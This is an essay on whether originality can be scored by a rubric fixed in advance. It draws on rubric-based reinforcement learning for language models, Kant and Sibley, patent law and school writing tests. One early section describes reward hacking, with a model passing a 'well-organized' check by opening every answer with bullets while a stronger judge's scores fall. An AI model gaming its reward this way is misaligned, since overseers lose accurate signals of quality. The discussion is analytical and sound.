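# Whether originality can be a criterion in a rubric written in advance

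## What a rubric is and what it means to ask one for originality

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, often with a weight for each criterion. Rubrics come from education. A teacher setting an essay might offer four points for a clear thesis, four for evidence and two for grammar, and pupils usually see the list before they start writing. Since about 2023, developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also used rubrics, at first to compare models and later to train them.

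Rubrics for stories, poems or designs often include some version of "the work is original". This is harder to specify in advance than a criterion like grammar, where a teacher can describe a grammatical sentence and then recognise one by the description. An original story departs from what readers already know. A rubric that doesn't describe the departure gives the marker little to go on, but if it does, anyone can produce that departure by following the description.

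### From a list to a score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently and reproducibly. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, while an analytic rubric gives separate marks for qualities such as style and coherence. An atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions, so the grader doesn't judge degree.

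The grader, usually called the judge, can be a person or another language model. Most developers use a language model during training because there are too many answers for people to grade. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each subject and 16 answers sampled per prompt. One pass through either set would produce about 320,000 answers to grade. They used a small, cheap language model as the judge.

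Their rubrics were atomic. For each prompt a stronger model wrote between 7 and 20 items, working from a reference answer, and labelled each item by importance. In one version of the method the judge passes or fails the answer on every item, and the score is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Gunjal and colleagues set the weight of an "essential" item at 1.0, an "important" one at 0.7 and an "optional" one at 0.3. With those weights, an invented rubric for a short story might look like this:

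| Item | Weight | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events follow from one another | 1.0 | pass | pass | fail |
| Is original | 0.7 | fail | pass | pass |
| Stays under 500 words | 0.3 | pass | fail | pass |
| Score | 2.0 in total | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Story A is competent but stale. Story B runs long but contains something new, and it ranks first under the formula, as it would for most readers. Story C is a jumble that nobody has written before, and it still receives half the available credit.

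### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a number for it (the reward), and undergoes a small adjustment that makes high-reward answers more probable in future. Rubric training uses the rubric score as that number. For each prompt the model writes several answers, known as rollouts. The judge scores them all, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. Rollouts that come out above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores.)

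Suppose a model writes four stories to one prompt, three of them like Story A and one like Story B. The average score is 0.70. Story B scores 0.15 above the average and each of the others 0.05 below it, so training pushes the model towards everything in Story B, including its excessive length and whatever feature led the judge to tick "is original". That feature could equally be a fresh idea or an odd name in the first line, and the scores would be the same.

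Subtracting the average also means that once every rollout passes "is original", the item adds 0.35 to each score and 0.35 to the average, and so cancels out. Such a criterion is saturated, meaning that nearly every answer meets it and it no longer separates better answers from worse ones. Chen and colleagues regard this as normal for a fixed rubric as training goes on. Saturation is harmless for a word limit, because the model has learned to keep to the limit, but it should worry a developer when the criterion is originality. If sixteen stories all open with the same startling image, a judge who scores each one separately may pass them all for that image, while a reader who saw them side by side would call none of them original.

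Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary and so always passes "well-organized", whatever the answer contains. The paper argues that a criterion rewarded the same way at every training step is "a stable target". Once the model has found an easy way to meet it, each further step reinforces the shortcut.

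They also measured the damage in a run on medical questions, where the training judge's scores kept climbing to 72% while a stronger judge's scores peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. The stronger judge was itself a language model, so its scores are only an estimate of quality. But if it had only been harsher by a constant amount, its scores would have kept rising along with the training judge's. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in fiction. The reward from a fixed rubric approached its ceiling, but the stories did not consistently improve.

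### The pull towards things that can be counted

Reinforcement learning has done best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. No comparable check exists for a short story. The older substitute was to train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, but Gunjal and colleagues point out that such models tend to reward superficial features such as length. A checklist seems to offer a middle way. Each item is explicit, a judge that is cheap to run can apply it, and a developer can see which items an answer failed. Checklists work best when their items are hard to misjudge, which favours things a judge can count.

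In March 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun published "The Human Skill That Eludes AI", an article in *The Atlantic* about why language models write badly. One of her sources had evaluated writing for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human ratings and whose researchers wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*. He was told to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction for "factuality" (Sun, *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, 2026). Sun said in an interview on the podcast Hard Fork that he had to mark a text down if it had three exclamation marks (*‘A.I.-Washing’ Layoffs? + Why L.L.M.s Can’t Write Well + Tokenmaxxing*, 2026).

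This is one contractor's account of one set of instructions, and one of the hosts remarked that they were not even bad advice. The example is useful because whoever wrote the instructions wanted to know whether the tone was right, couldn't write a criterion for it that different raters would apply consistently, and wrote down something countable instead.

Rubrics written by language models also drift towards format and length and away from requirements that people leave unstated, according to research cited by Chen and colleagues, so human haste is not the only cause. They also cite a test on legal work in which item-by-item scoring had a correlation of only 0.15 with the experts' ranking of quality, against 0.91 when judges compared two answers at a time. Legal drafting is very different from fiction, but there is no obvious reason why a checklist should do better on stories. RM Compare's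 *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* (2026) argues that automated marking in schools gives little weight to voice and originality because they are harder to specify than structure or vocabulary. The company sells software for comparing work in pairs, so it has an interest in the failure of checklists, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

Sun draws a milder conclusion. On the podcast she called literary quality ineffable and hard to put in a rubric, but in her written account a few days later she judged this perhaps the easiest of the obstacles to overcome. She argues that nobody forces the laboratories to let philistines write the rubrics, and that a better reader could write a better one. If she is right, the exclamation marks show only that somebody wrote a poor rubric. Originality may be a harder case, since even an excellent reader might be unable to write a criterion for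 it in advance.

### What "original" asks for

Psychologists who study creativity mostly define it as requiring both originality and effectiveness. *The Standard Definition of Creativity*, a 2012 paper by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, sets out this definition and traces its clearest early statement to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. Other writers call the first part "novelty" and the second "usefulness", "value" or "appropriateness". For a piece of writing, appropriateness means that the text makes sense and fits its context. The definition needs this second part because novelty alone is easy to achieve, since even a page of random letters is almost certainly new.

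Runco and Jaeger's "originality" therefore covers only novelty. A teacher or developer who asks for an original story nearly always wants both parts of the standard definition. The weighted formula fits this badly because it adds the two parts up, whereas the definition requires both. This is how the incoherent Story C got half marks. More generally, Chen and colleagues point out that a plain weighted sum treats every item as independent, although some items only deserve credit once others have passed. A developer can fix this by making coherence a precondition, or by showing the judge the entire rubric and asking for a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from the second approach, though on medicine and science. With a single rating, however, the developer can no longer see what earned the mark.

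Originality also depends on whom the work is supposed to be new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if many others have had it before. She calls it historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a P-creative idea, but not an H-creative one, because others had it first. Her teacher may rightly give her full marks, even though a journal editor would rightly reject the result.

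The criterion "is original" does not specify whether the judge should look for P-creativity or H-creativity, and neither is visible on the page. To detect P-creativity, a judge would have to know what the writer already knew. To detect H-creativity, the judge would have to know everything anyone has written, so in practice the judge compares the work with a smaller reference set, such as the rest of the class, a collection of web pages, or whatever the judge happens to remember. Relying on a reference set breaks one of Gunjal and colleagues' rules for a good rubric, that a judge should be able to assess each item in isolation, without outside context. A judge can check "stays under 500 words" from the text alone but cannot check "is original" that way, because the same text may be new one year and stale the next.

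### Three ways to write the criterion

A descriptive criterion is more specific than the bare phrase because it names the features that will count as original. Sun quotes one from a list that literary agents, professors and writing students drew up for judging short stories: "Does the story contain turns that are both surprising and appropriate?" This criterion includes both halves of the standard definition, and a writer can see from it roughly what to supply, namely turns.

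A comparative criterion requires the work to differ from a named body of other work, the reference set, without specifying how. An example is "The plot differs from the plots of all the other answers to this prompt." The same wording can produce different verdicts over the years because the reference set may change. If the developer freezes the reference set, a writer can find something it lacks and reuse that indefinitely.

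Negative criteria state what the work must avoid: "The story contains none of the phrases on the attached list of clichés." Rubrics for training already include such items. Gunjal and colleagues call them pitfalls and give them a weight of 0.9, close to that of an essential item. A grader can count listed phrases as easily as exclamation marks, but the count can't distinguish a story that avoids every cliché because its ideas are new from a dull story that also avoids them.

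### The question

One theoretical result seems to bear on whether a criterion of originality can be fixed before the work exists. Chen and colleagues report a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality with which the resulting scores have no correlation. The proof does not show whether readers' sense of originality is such a standard. Their remedy is to write new criteria for each task, but this does not remove the difficulty, since a rubric written for each prompt still comes before the story. The philosophical objection, which goes back to Kant, is more direct: if there were a rule for being original, following it would not be originality.

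A separate worry is that even a description of novelty that is accurate when written becomes a target. Pupils read the mark scheme, and training pushes a model towards whatever passed before. If "surprising turns" earn the mark, pupils and models will produce many of them, and a reader who has met the same turn in forty stories is no longer surprised by it. To judge how quickly this happens, and whether it happens to comparative and negative criteria as surely as to descriptive ones, we need to look at what people and models have done when given such a target.

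## The argument that no rule can be given for originality

The classic statement of the objection is in Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant wanted to explain how fine art is possible. He thought that making something on purpose requires a rule, since otherwise the result is an accident, yet nobody can derive a beautiful poem from a rule. He concluded that the artist's own nature supplies the rule, and he called the talent for supplying it genius. Because genius produces things for which "no definite rule can be given", he held that originality is its primary property.

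Kant also required the products of genius to be exemplary, because "there may also be original nonsense". Exemplary products can serve other people as a standard of judgement and as models for their own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that writers often credit this passage with anticipating the psychologists' standard definition, although the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird dispute that reading. Being exemplary is in any case a higher bar than being appropriate, since a competent story can suit its context without anyone taking it as a model.

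On Kant's account, other people have to gather the rule for an original work from the work once it is finished. Homer could not have taught anyone to have his ideas, because he did not know how he came by them. Newton could show every step of his reasoning, so Kant would not call even him a genius. Less gifted artists collect rules from the finished work and teach them to one another, forming a school of imitators. A rubric that lists features of admired stories is also a rule drawn from finished work. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of Margaret Boden's work, Arnold Schoenberg arrived at atonal music by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key. A composition teacher who afterwards gave marks for dropping that requirement would be describing Schoenberg's originality correctly but rewarding students for copying him.

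Kant thought artists still need rules. He held that poetry requires correct language and metre, and he mocked people who thought abandoning rules made them look like geniuses. Where invention and good judgement conflict, he would sacrifice some of the invention. He could therefore have accepted most of an ordinary rubric.

All this concerns making art, whereas a rubric is used to judge it. Kant had a separate argument about judging. If a poem does not please him, he writes, a critic who shows that it obeys every accepted rule will not change his mind, and he would sooner suppose that the rules are wrong. He compares himself to a diner who is told that a dish contains all his favourite ingredients and still insists on tasting it. A person could accept one of these arguments without the other, but they are hard to separate in rubric training because the model learns to make whatever the judge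 checks for.

### A target that nobody can describe yet

The philosopher Vincent Tomas gave a different reason in a 1958 paper, "Creativity in Art", which Glickman (1976) quotes at length in *Creativity in the Arts* before criticising it. Tomas contrasts the artist with a rifleman, who knows what his target is and which rules to follow to hit it. If the rifleman misses, he has broken one of the rules. An artist does not know at the start what the target is. Tomas allows that a sculptor might know exactly how a statue will look before touching the stone, but says that the creative act is then already over and only the carving remains. The artist still exercises what Tomas calls "critical control", the ability to tell that certain directions are wrong without being able to say where the right one leads.

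Glickman rejects most of Tomas's theory, partly because many uncreative artists also work without knowing how their work will turn out. But he accepts that someone who knows exactly what the product will be has, in a sense, already created it. If a rubric described an original story completely, it would contain the story, and the credit would belong to whoever wrote the rubric.

No real rubric specifies a work in full detail, which limits what the argument can show. In *The Programming Theory of Creativity*, Allen (2025) separates broad intentions, such as wanting to see what happens when one paints with closed eyes, from specific ones, such as putting an orange stroke here. A broad intention makes some results more likely without settling which one occurs, so the painter can intend to make something and still be surprised by it. Someone filling in a paint-by-numbers kit has no room for such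 surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a similar distinction by the philosopher Berys Gaut. An exact plan excludes creativity because it fixes the outcome and every step towards it, but a rule of thumb does not, because it leaves choices to the person using it.

"Turns that are both surprising and appropriate" is a rule of thumb, so Tomas's argument does not count against it. But the criterion is so loose that the judge must still decide which turns are surprising and which are appropriate.

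### What the judge has to go on

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) argues that no list of plain features, however long, guarantees that a word like "delicate" applies. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can confirm a plain feature, such as kneeling figures in the foreground of a painting. Seeing that the painting is balanced, or that a plot is trite, takes what Sibley calls taste, by which he means an ability to notice things, not a set of preferences.

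A vase that is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled may be delicate, but it may also be insipid. Sibley contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". Nobody can list everything that makes a person intelligent either, but if someone grasps instructions quickly, organises evidence well and plays strong chess, at some point we can't deny that they are intelligent. Playing good chess can also only count in favour of intelligence. Features of artworks are less dependable, since a regular metre can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous.

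If Sibley is right, many features can make one story better and another worse. The weighted formula can't account for this, however the weights are adjusted, because passing an ordinary item can only raise the score.

Sibley does allow that features can rule out an aesthetic word. If all the colours in a painting are pale pastels, the painting cannot be garish. This gives negative criteria some support, since a story in which every phrase is a cliché cannot be fresh. But the support is weak, because a painting can be garish even if much of it is pale, and a fresh story could likewise presumably contain a few stock phrases. Sibley also says that even if we knew a thing had none of the features that count against grace, we could not conclude that it was graceful.

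Sibley's list of aesthetic words includes "trite" but not "original". A judge who had read enough could establish by comparison alone that a plot was new, but would need taste to decide whether it was any good. Sibley's argument therefore bears mainly on the part of the standard definition that concerns value. He also argues from examples and concedes a few exceptions, including a face so disfigured that a description alone would justify calling it ugly.

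A developer could reply that a rubric does not need guarantees. Sibley imagines a man without taste who, by careful observation, works out rules for when other people call things delicate. The man often says the right thing, but a slight change in the object can make his rules fail, and Sibley objects that he is only guessing. A good guess would be enough for many purposes. For example, a rule that agreed with expert readers nine times in ten would work for sorting stories whose writers had never heard of it.

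### The self-defeat argument

The trouble starts when the writers do hear of it. If a potter learned the man's rules, she could turn out pale, thin, curved vases all day, and he would pass every one, including the insipid ones. Novelty is still more fragile than delicacy. A delicate vase stays delicate when there are a thousand like it, but an original one does not stay original. The argument can be set out in steps:

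1. A feature makes a story original only while it is rare among the stories that its readers know.
2. A descriptive criterion names such a feature and gives credit for it.
3. Writers who want the credit will put the feature into their stories.
4. When enough of them do so, readers meet the feature often.
5. The criterion then gives credit for a feature that no longer makes a story original.

Suppose a magazine receives 100 stories a month. In January, two of them end with a letter in which a minor character contradicts the narrator. The editors admire both and add "closes with a document that overturns the narrator's account" to their published rubric. In February, 80 of the 100 stories end that way.

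In information theory, an event's surprisal measures how surprising it is and equals $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the event's probability. For a reader who knows how common the ending is, its surprisal falls from 5.6 bits to 0.3. Suppose passing the item adds 0.35 to a score, as "is original" did in the earlier invented rubric. The table shows how far the item alone moves a story above or below the average.

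| Stories with the ending | Surprisal of the ending | Story with it | Story without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 5.6 bits | +0.343 | −0.007 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.3 bits | +0.07 | −0.28 |

In February, 80 of the 100 stories share an ending. The 20 with other endings are the unusual ones in this respect, and each loses 0.28. The criterion is not yet saturated, so it still separates the stories, but it favours the common ending over the rare ones. If the stories were a model's rollouts, training would keep pushing the remaining 20 per cent towards the common ending. The model would not need to read the rubric, because it would learn this preference from the reward.

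The first step of the argument depends on who the readers are. If the 80 stories went to 80 different children, none of whom had met the trick before, every child might be delighted. The editors get tired of it because they read all 80.

The third step assumes that writers know what earns credit, or that training leads them to it, and that they can supply it. Against the second assumption, Kant gives the example of Petrus Camper, an anatomist who described exactly how the best shoe must be made but who, Kant suspects, could not have made one. Writers can easily close a story with a letter if that earns credit. But if a competition announced that it rewards jokes that make a stranger laugh out loud, entrants would still find such jokes hard to write the following year.

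The fourth step depends on how narrowly the criterion describes the feature. A hundred stories might each meet a demand for "unexpected developments" in a different way. The easiest way still spreads, though probably more slowly than a narrowly described feature would. But a criterion this broad gives the judge little more help than the phrase "is original".

The argument predicts behaviour rather than proving a contradiction. It should hold for descriptive criteria that are specific enough to apply mechanically and easy to satisfy, provided somebody wants the credit. It does not predict how quickly the behaviour will appear, and it does not apply to a criterion that names no feature.

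### Frozen and updated reference sets

Glickman says that judgements of creativity are implicitly comparative, like calling a man tall. A comparative criterion makes the comparison explicit.

Let $\text{dist}(x,y)$ be some measure of how different two stories are, from 0 for identical stories up to 1. The distance between a story $x$ and a reference set $R$ is its distance from the nearest story in the set:

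$$D(x,R) = \min_{y \in R} \text{dist}(x,y)$$

Suppose a story passes if this distance is at least 0.3. The first story with the letter ending, $x_1$, is 0.5 away from anything in the original set $R_0$, so it passes. A second writer then produces a close imitation, $x_2$, which is 0.1 away from $x_1$.

If the set is frozen, the judge compares the imitation, $x_2$, with $R_0$ too. If the measure behaves like ordinary distance, $x_2$ must be at least $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ away from everything in $R_0$, so it passes, as will the next 78. The criterion doesn't mention letters or narrators, but once one writer has found a gap in a frozen set, everyone else can use it. A frozen comparative criterion therefore fails in much the same way as a descriptive one, except that writers have to discover the feature themselves.

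If the set is updated, each story joins it after the judge has scored it:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} \cup \{x_t\}$$

The imitation is now compared with $R_1$, which contains $x_1$. Its distance from the set is at most 0.1, so it fails. The body of work to which the wording refers has changed, but the wording has not, so the editors could have written the criterion years earlier. The self-defeat argument does not apply, because a feature's spread makes it stop earning credit.

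Updating the set can be unfair to people who reach the same idea independently. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus on their own, but a judge with an updated set would pass whichever of them submitted first and fail the other as a copyist. The updated criterion approximates what Boden calls historical creativity, where an idea is new to everyone, and leaves out psychological creativity, where it is new to the person who has it. It may therefore suit a publisher better than a teacher, who may want to credit students for ideas that are new to them.

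### Patent law as a standing rule

Patent offices have long applied a comparative criterion. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, an invention must be useful, novel and nonobvious. It must pass all three tests, so a novel but useless machine gets no patent, whereas Story C earned half marks.

Novelty means difference from the prior art, which is roughly everything already public in the field. New patents join the prior art when they appear, so it updates itself. An invention must also be nonobvious. Under the statute as it stood in 2007, an examiner had to refuse a patent if the step beyond the prior art would have been obvious, at the time of the invention, to a person with ordinary skill in that field. This wording doesn't mention any feature of a good invention, so it gives inventors nothing to copy. The reasoning behind it goes back to a Supreme Court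 decision of 1851, when nobody could have described an electronic throttle.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007) concerned Steven Engelgau's patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic throttle sensor mounted at a fixed pivot. An earlier patent, Asano, described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot. Another, Smith, explained that the sensor should go on a fixed part of the pedal so that the wires would not chafe. Teleflex held the exclusive licence to Engelgau's patent and sued a rival, KSR, for adding a sensor to an adjustable pedal of its own.

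The appeals court for patent cases had tried to judge obviousness more uniformly with a test called "teaching, suggestion, or motivation". Under this test, a combination of known parts was obvious only if the prior art, the problem itself or the knowledge of skilled people gave some reason to combine them. The court applied the test strictly and found for Teleflex. It reasoned that an engineer who wanted to place a sensor would have had no reason to look at Asano's pedal, because Asano had designed it to solve a different problem.

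The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It accepted that the test contained a useful insight but objected to turning such insights into "rigid and mandatory formulas". It wrote that the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and would have seen that Asano's pedal was a good place for a sensor.

This standard for newness was fixed in advance and has survived generations of people trying to satisfy it, but it survived as a broad question for a judge to answer. The attempt to reduce that question to something easier to check produced a test that a predictable combination passed, because the court could find no sufficiently specific reason for making the combination. The opinion also describes an updated reference set in ordinary language: advances, once shared, "define a new threshold from which innovation starts once more".

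People who judge fiction lack some of the help that patent examiners have. An engineer can test whether a pedal works. And since the law asks what a skilled person would have found obvious, the trial court could define that person as somebody with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, who knew about pedal controls. It is much less clear who the equivalent person would be for short stories.

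### Recognising what nobody could describe

A rubric can also rely on a reader to recognise good new work without describing it in advance. People can often recognise such work even when they could not have made or specified it. Kant's theory allows for this, since it holds that producing art takes genius but judging it takes only taste. Tomas's artist depends on the same ability when rejecting a wrong direction. Royce Sadler, a researcher on educational assessment, gives a related argument against relying on preset criteria, which is that markers notice qualities in a piece of work that the criteria did not mention.

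On this view, "the reader finds it fresh" is a legitimate criterion, although it only specifies whom to ask. It also has some protection against self-defeat, because a reader who remembers forty stories that end with a letter will be bored by the forty-first, even if nobody amends the rubric. A judge who reads each story with no memory of the others lacks this protection.

Recognising originality without a rule also has weaknesses. Kant describes a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful despite what the public and his friends say, and who changes his mind only years later, when his judgement has sharpened. The U.S. Supreme Court warned of hindsight, which can make a real advance look obvious once somebody has explained it. If Kant is right that original work must also be exemplary, it can't be fully judged until other artists have had a chance to learn from it. That is too late for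 a teacher who has to return marks by the end of term, or for a training run in which rewards have to be assigned within minutes.

### Difference, worth and the choice of comparison

A story can be very different from everything in the reference set and still be worthless. Comparative criteria encourage such stories, because the easiest way to be different is often to be odd. Kant called this mannerism, in which an artist aims at singularity for its own sake instead of finding a form that suits the idea. Glickman quotes the philosopher William Kennick to similar effect. Anyone can see that two poems differ, but judging which is more creative requires knowing comparable poems and seeing the point of the innovation. An updated reference set supplies the comparable poems, but the judge must still see why the innovation matters.

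Somebody also has to choose the reference set, and the choice can decide the verdict. The patent office rejected a broader version of Engelgau's claim as obvious, then allowed a narrower one because it specified a fixed pivot. Engelgau had not listed Asano's pedal, which also had a fixed pivot, in his application. The trial court thought the office would have rejected the narrower claim too if the examiner had seen Asano's pedal. For art, Glickman proposes comparing a work with whatever its maker could reasonably be expected to know. He borrows another of Kennick's examples, a painter in Siberia who has never heard of Cézanne and produces canvases just like Cézanne's late ones. Glickman would call this painter creative, but a judge who compared the canvases with Cézanne's would not.

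Even with the set agreed, someone still has to decide what $\text{dist}(x,y)$ measures. Suppose one pupil sets Cinderella in a shipping office and tells it in sentences nobody has written before, and another invents a new plot and tells it entirely in stock phrases. A teacher who compares wording will give the originality marks to the first pupil, and one who compares plots will give them to the second.

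## Marking creative work: criteria set beforehand and panels left free

Universities were marking short stories against lists of criteria long before language models were trained on such lists. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, dates the spread of these lists to the mid-1990s, when many university teachers moved from giving a single overall mark to scoring work criterion by criterion. Students' grades depend on these lists, so creative writing courses should be a good place to find out how well originality works as a criterion.

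### The wording of the schemes

The *Creative Writing (Fiction) Marking Rubric* of Carlow College, Ireland, includes "highly original and inventive in treatment of theme and genre" among the qualities of a first-class story. Lower grades correspond to "a good degree of originality", then to some, limited, minimal and no originality. Markers can use this scale to turn a judgment of originality into a grade, but it doesn't help them make the judgment. A British guideline quoted by Mozaffari in *An Analytical Rubric for Assessing Creativity in Creative Writing* (2013) is just as brief, stating that the best work "will be striking and original". Neither scheme specifies which works to compare a story with, so markers must rely on memory.

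Carlow College also gives students negative criteria, which include avoiding clichés, stock characters, hackneyed dialogue and derivative story-worlds. The college attaches no list of clichés, so the marker again has to recognise them from memory.

The educational researcher Susan Brookhart tried to be more specific in *Assessing Creativity* (2013), an article for the American educators' association ASCD. One row of her rubric covers how a pupil combines ideas. At the bottom level the pupil copies ideas from sources, and at the next the combinations derive from other people's thinking. At the third level the pupil combines ideas in "original ways", and at the top in "original and surprising ways". A teacher can check for copying by looking at the pupil's sources, but only the teacher's own surprise separates the top two levels. In Brookhart's example, pupils had to draw a picture out of polygons,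 and one boy combined baking with football. She rated his picture as more original than a classmate's house and tree because she wasn't used to seeing baking and football together. She meant the rubric for feedback, and wrote that she does "not recommend grading creativity".

### A rubric that leaves originality out

Mozaffari, who taught in Iran, complains that criteria like these are too vague to measure. One writer she reviews associates originality with creativity but never explains what originality involves or how a marker could identify it in a text. She also objects to schemes that give more than half the marks to features such as spelling and organisation.

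Her own rubric has four criteria: image, characterisation, voice and story. To be rated excellent for image, a piece must be full of concrete details that suggest something beyond themselves, and contain at most one abstraction, generalisation or judgement. For characterisation, the writer should reveal people through what they do, say and think, instead of telling readers what they are like.

Two raters used the rubric to score 32 pieces by literature students, and their scores had a correlation of 0.79. Mozaffari then asked a professor of literature to rank 16 of the pieces by his own idea of creativity. His ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from the rubric, higher than the 0.61 between the two raters' rankings. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one professor and 16 pieces.

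However, the criteria no longer include the word "original". They are mostly the standard workshop advice to show and not tell, which a writer can follow with stale material. To illustrate good characterisation, Mozaffari replaces "Stanley was very angry" with a passage that begins "Stanley's eyes blazed as he surveyed the room". The second version shows the anger, but blazing eyes are a cliché, and a marker at Carlow College might well deduct marks for them.

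### Sadler's objections to preset criteria

Sadler thinks the problem is the method itself, so better-worded criteria would not fix it. He is concerned with work that can succeed in many forms, such as essays, designs and stories. In his account, markers rarely judge such work one criterion at a time. They form a view of the whole as they read, notice particular strengths and faults, and fill in the criteria afterwards.

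A marker's overall judgement of a piece often differs from the total of its marks on separate criteria. A piece the marker thinks brilliant may not be outstanding on every criterion, while another does well on each of them and is still mediocre. Most markers trust their overall judgement more, so some adjust the separate marks until the total matches it. They seldom admit this to students, because it looks like fudging.

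Part of the explanation is that a total hides how the marks are distributed. A story with 7 out of 10 on each of four criteria gets the same 28 as one with 10, 10, 4 and 4, although a reader might find the first forgettable and the second superb. Like any weighted sum, the total also leaves out how qualities combine, and even six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact. Requiring a high standard on every criterion, as Carlow College does for marks of 75 and above, would seem to rule out those marks for a brilliant story told entirely in shopping lists if its dialogue was weak.

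Sadler's next objection matters most for originality. He once collected more than 50 criteria from published lists for written work, whereas a typical rubric has between 6 and 12, so a marker will eventually meet a piece whose decisive quality is not on the list. Because the list works as an implicit contract with the students, the marker must either ignore that quality or quietly count it under another heading. This is especially likely with an original story, since its merit may be something nobody thought to list. Sadler says that these contracts almost never have an escape clause, but Carlow College's does. It allows that "other dimensions of your prose may be considered" because every work of fiction is different. This lets a marker reward a quality that nobody foresaw, though students can't know in advance what it will be.

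Sadler also points out that criteria which look separate on paper can overlap in use. After scoring the first few, a marker may have little left to describe under the later ones. Sadler relied on conversations with academics and gives no counts, but Humphry (2020), in *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing*, found numerical evidence of overlap in Australia's national school writing test. Persuasive essays received top marks for both "audience" and "ideas" 1.9 times as often when one marker scored both criteria as when different markers did. Scores for stories showed signs of the same overlap. Humphry could not establish the cause, but thought markers' overall impressions were the most likely one. He recommended giving the most able writers a holistic score on the criteria that concern a writer's choices, rather than conventions such as spelling.

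Sadler's alternative is to judge the whole piece first and let the relevant criteria emerge from it. He doesn't want to return to impression marking, which has well-documented faults, such as giving a middling essay a lower mark when it follows several excellent ones. He proposes that students learn to make overall judgements by appraising their classmates' work alongside an anonymous answer written by the teacher, then writing down their reasons.

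### The case for telling students

Defenders of rubrics reply that it is unfair to mark students by standards they have never seen. Published criteria let students shape their work to the task and understand how they got their grade, and protect them from a teacher's unstated tastes. Jönsson and Prins, who edited a collection of research on sharing criteria with students, cite evidence that doing so can improve performance, reduce anxiety and help students manage their own learning, though they acknowledge that the practice is contested.

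Sadler agrees that students should know the grounds of judgement before they are graded, and objects only to using a fixed list to tell them. His method would take a lot of teaching time, and a student with a sceptical marker might still prefer a list to appeal to. But the fairness argument is weaker for originality than for most criteria, because students learn almost nothing about what to do from the phrase "highly original", and wording specific enough to help them would encourage formulaic work.

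### What Australian pupils learn to aim at

NAPLAN, the Australian test that Humphry reviewed, gives some idea of how this happens. Pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 sit it, and when the task is a story, they have 40 minutes to plan, write and edit it. The *2026 NAPLAN Writing marking guide* (2026), from ACARA, the authority that runs the test, divides 47 marks among ten criteria. Originality is not one of them, but some descriptions of high-scoring work come close to it.

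ETAWA's *NAPLAN Writing Strategies* (2020), a handout from the English teachers' association of Western Australia, turns the top descriptions into tips for pupils. The association was working from the guide then in use, but its tips correspond closely to the 2026 wording:

| Criterion | High-scoring work, according to ACARA | Tip from ETAWA |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Language choices may "subvert expectations" | "Put a twist in the tail of your tale" |
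| Text structure | Devices such as flashbacks, cliffhangers and twists | Use a flashback and finish on a cliffhanger |
| Ideas | May include "unexpected topics" | Take a well-known theme and add a twist, such as a runaway whose best friend is a stray dog |

ACARA presents its descriptions as examples of what markers may see, and its examples of high-scoring ideas also include heroic quests and whodunnits. The handout turns these descriptions into instructions, as the self-defeat argument predicts. It does not show how many pupils followed the advice, or whether markers grew tired of twists. The same association's training slides, *Unpacking the NAPLAN Narrative Marking Guide* (ETAWA, 2020), describe higher-scoring work as moving "from cliché to originality" and tell teachers not to let pupils adopt a checklist approach.

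ACARA also requires markers to score plainly unoriginal stories as if they were original. One of its sample scripts, which retells part of the published fantasy novel *Eragon* from memory, gets 3 out of 5 for ideas and 26 out of 47 overall. ACARA reasons that no marker will recognise every source, so penalties would presumably depend on luck. The rule is sensible for a literacy test, but under it a pupil gets the same credit for borrowing a plot as for inventing one.

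The best-known critic of the test is Les Perelman, an American researcher on writing assessment who wrote a 2018 report commissioned by a teachers' union. In the NSW Teachers Federation's *NAPLAN fosters bad writing* (2018), he calls the main writing task "poorly designed and executed" compared with tests in Canada, the US and the UK. To expose the marking scheme, he also wrote a guide to getting a top score, published as School News' *NAPLAN cheat sheet*. He begins by telling pupils to memorise the official list of difficult words and sprinkle them through the essay without worrying much about what they mean. ETAWA gave a milder version of this advice in earnest: "Use 10+ difficult words".

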